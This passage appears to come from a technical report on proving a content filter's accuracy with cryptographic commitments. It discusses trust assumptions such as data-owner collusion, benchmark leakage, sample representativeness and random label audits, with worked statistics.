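All these methods depend on the honesty of whoever supplies the test data. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues assume that the data owner does not collude with the researchers, because an owner with the unencrypted data could run any number of tests outside STAR and tell a researcher which one to submit. If the provider of the content filter collected and labelled the messages itself, encrypting them afterwards would prove nothing about its earlier tests. STAR also needs at least one honest server to keep the data secret and, if the servers maintain the log, an honest majority to keep the log correct.

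The checker must also trust that the provider has no other copy of the data, which it could have without any collusion. Rajore and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers may have leaked 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to the owner of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by testing the models through ordinary interfaces. The safest test data are messages that users write after the provider has committed to its filter.

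A proof of the score also cannot show that the sample represents the traffic the filter will handle. Luck and colleagues' theorem assumes independent draws from the right population. The website could commit to a list of all its messages and use a random number that nobody controls to pick 1,000 of them. This would prove that the draw from the list was random, but the checker would still have to trust that the list was complete and that later traffic will be similar.

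Rajore and colleagues describe a way to check the labels without opening the whole test set. The owner commits to every labelled message separately. An auditor picks some at random, and the owner reveals only those. If all 100 labels in a sample are correct, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the whole set is correct, with a failure probability of about 0.6%. The owner must also prove that the test used the same committed set, since otherwise it could show the auditor a good set and test on a bad one.

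For a 5% certificate, labels that are 95% correct are not nearly accurate enough. Up to 50 of the 1,000 labels could be wrong, more than the 38 errors the filter is allowed. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of labels are wrong, the auditor would have to check about 300 and find no mistakes. Even then, ten labels could be wrong, and a filter with 38 reported errors might have made 48.
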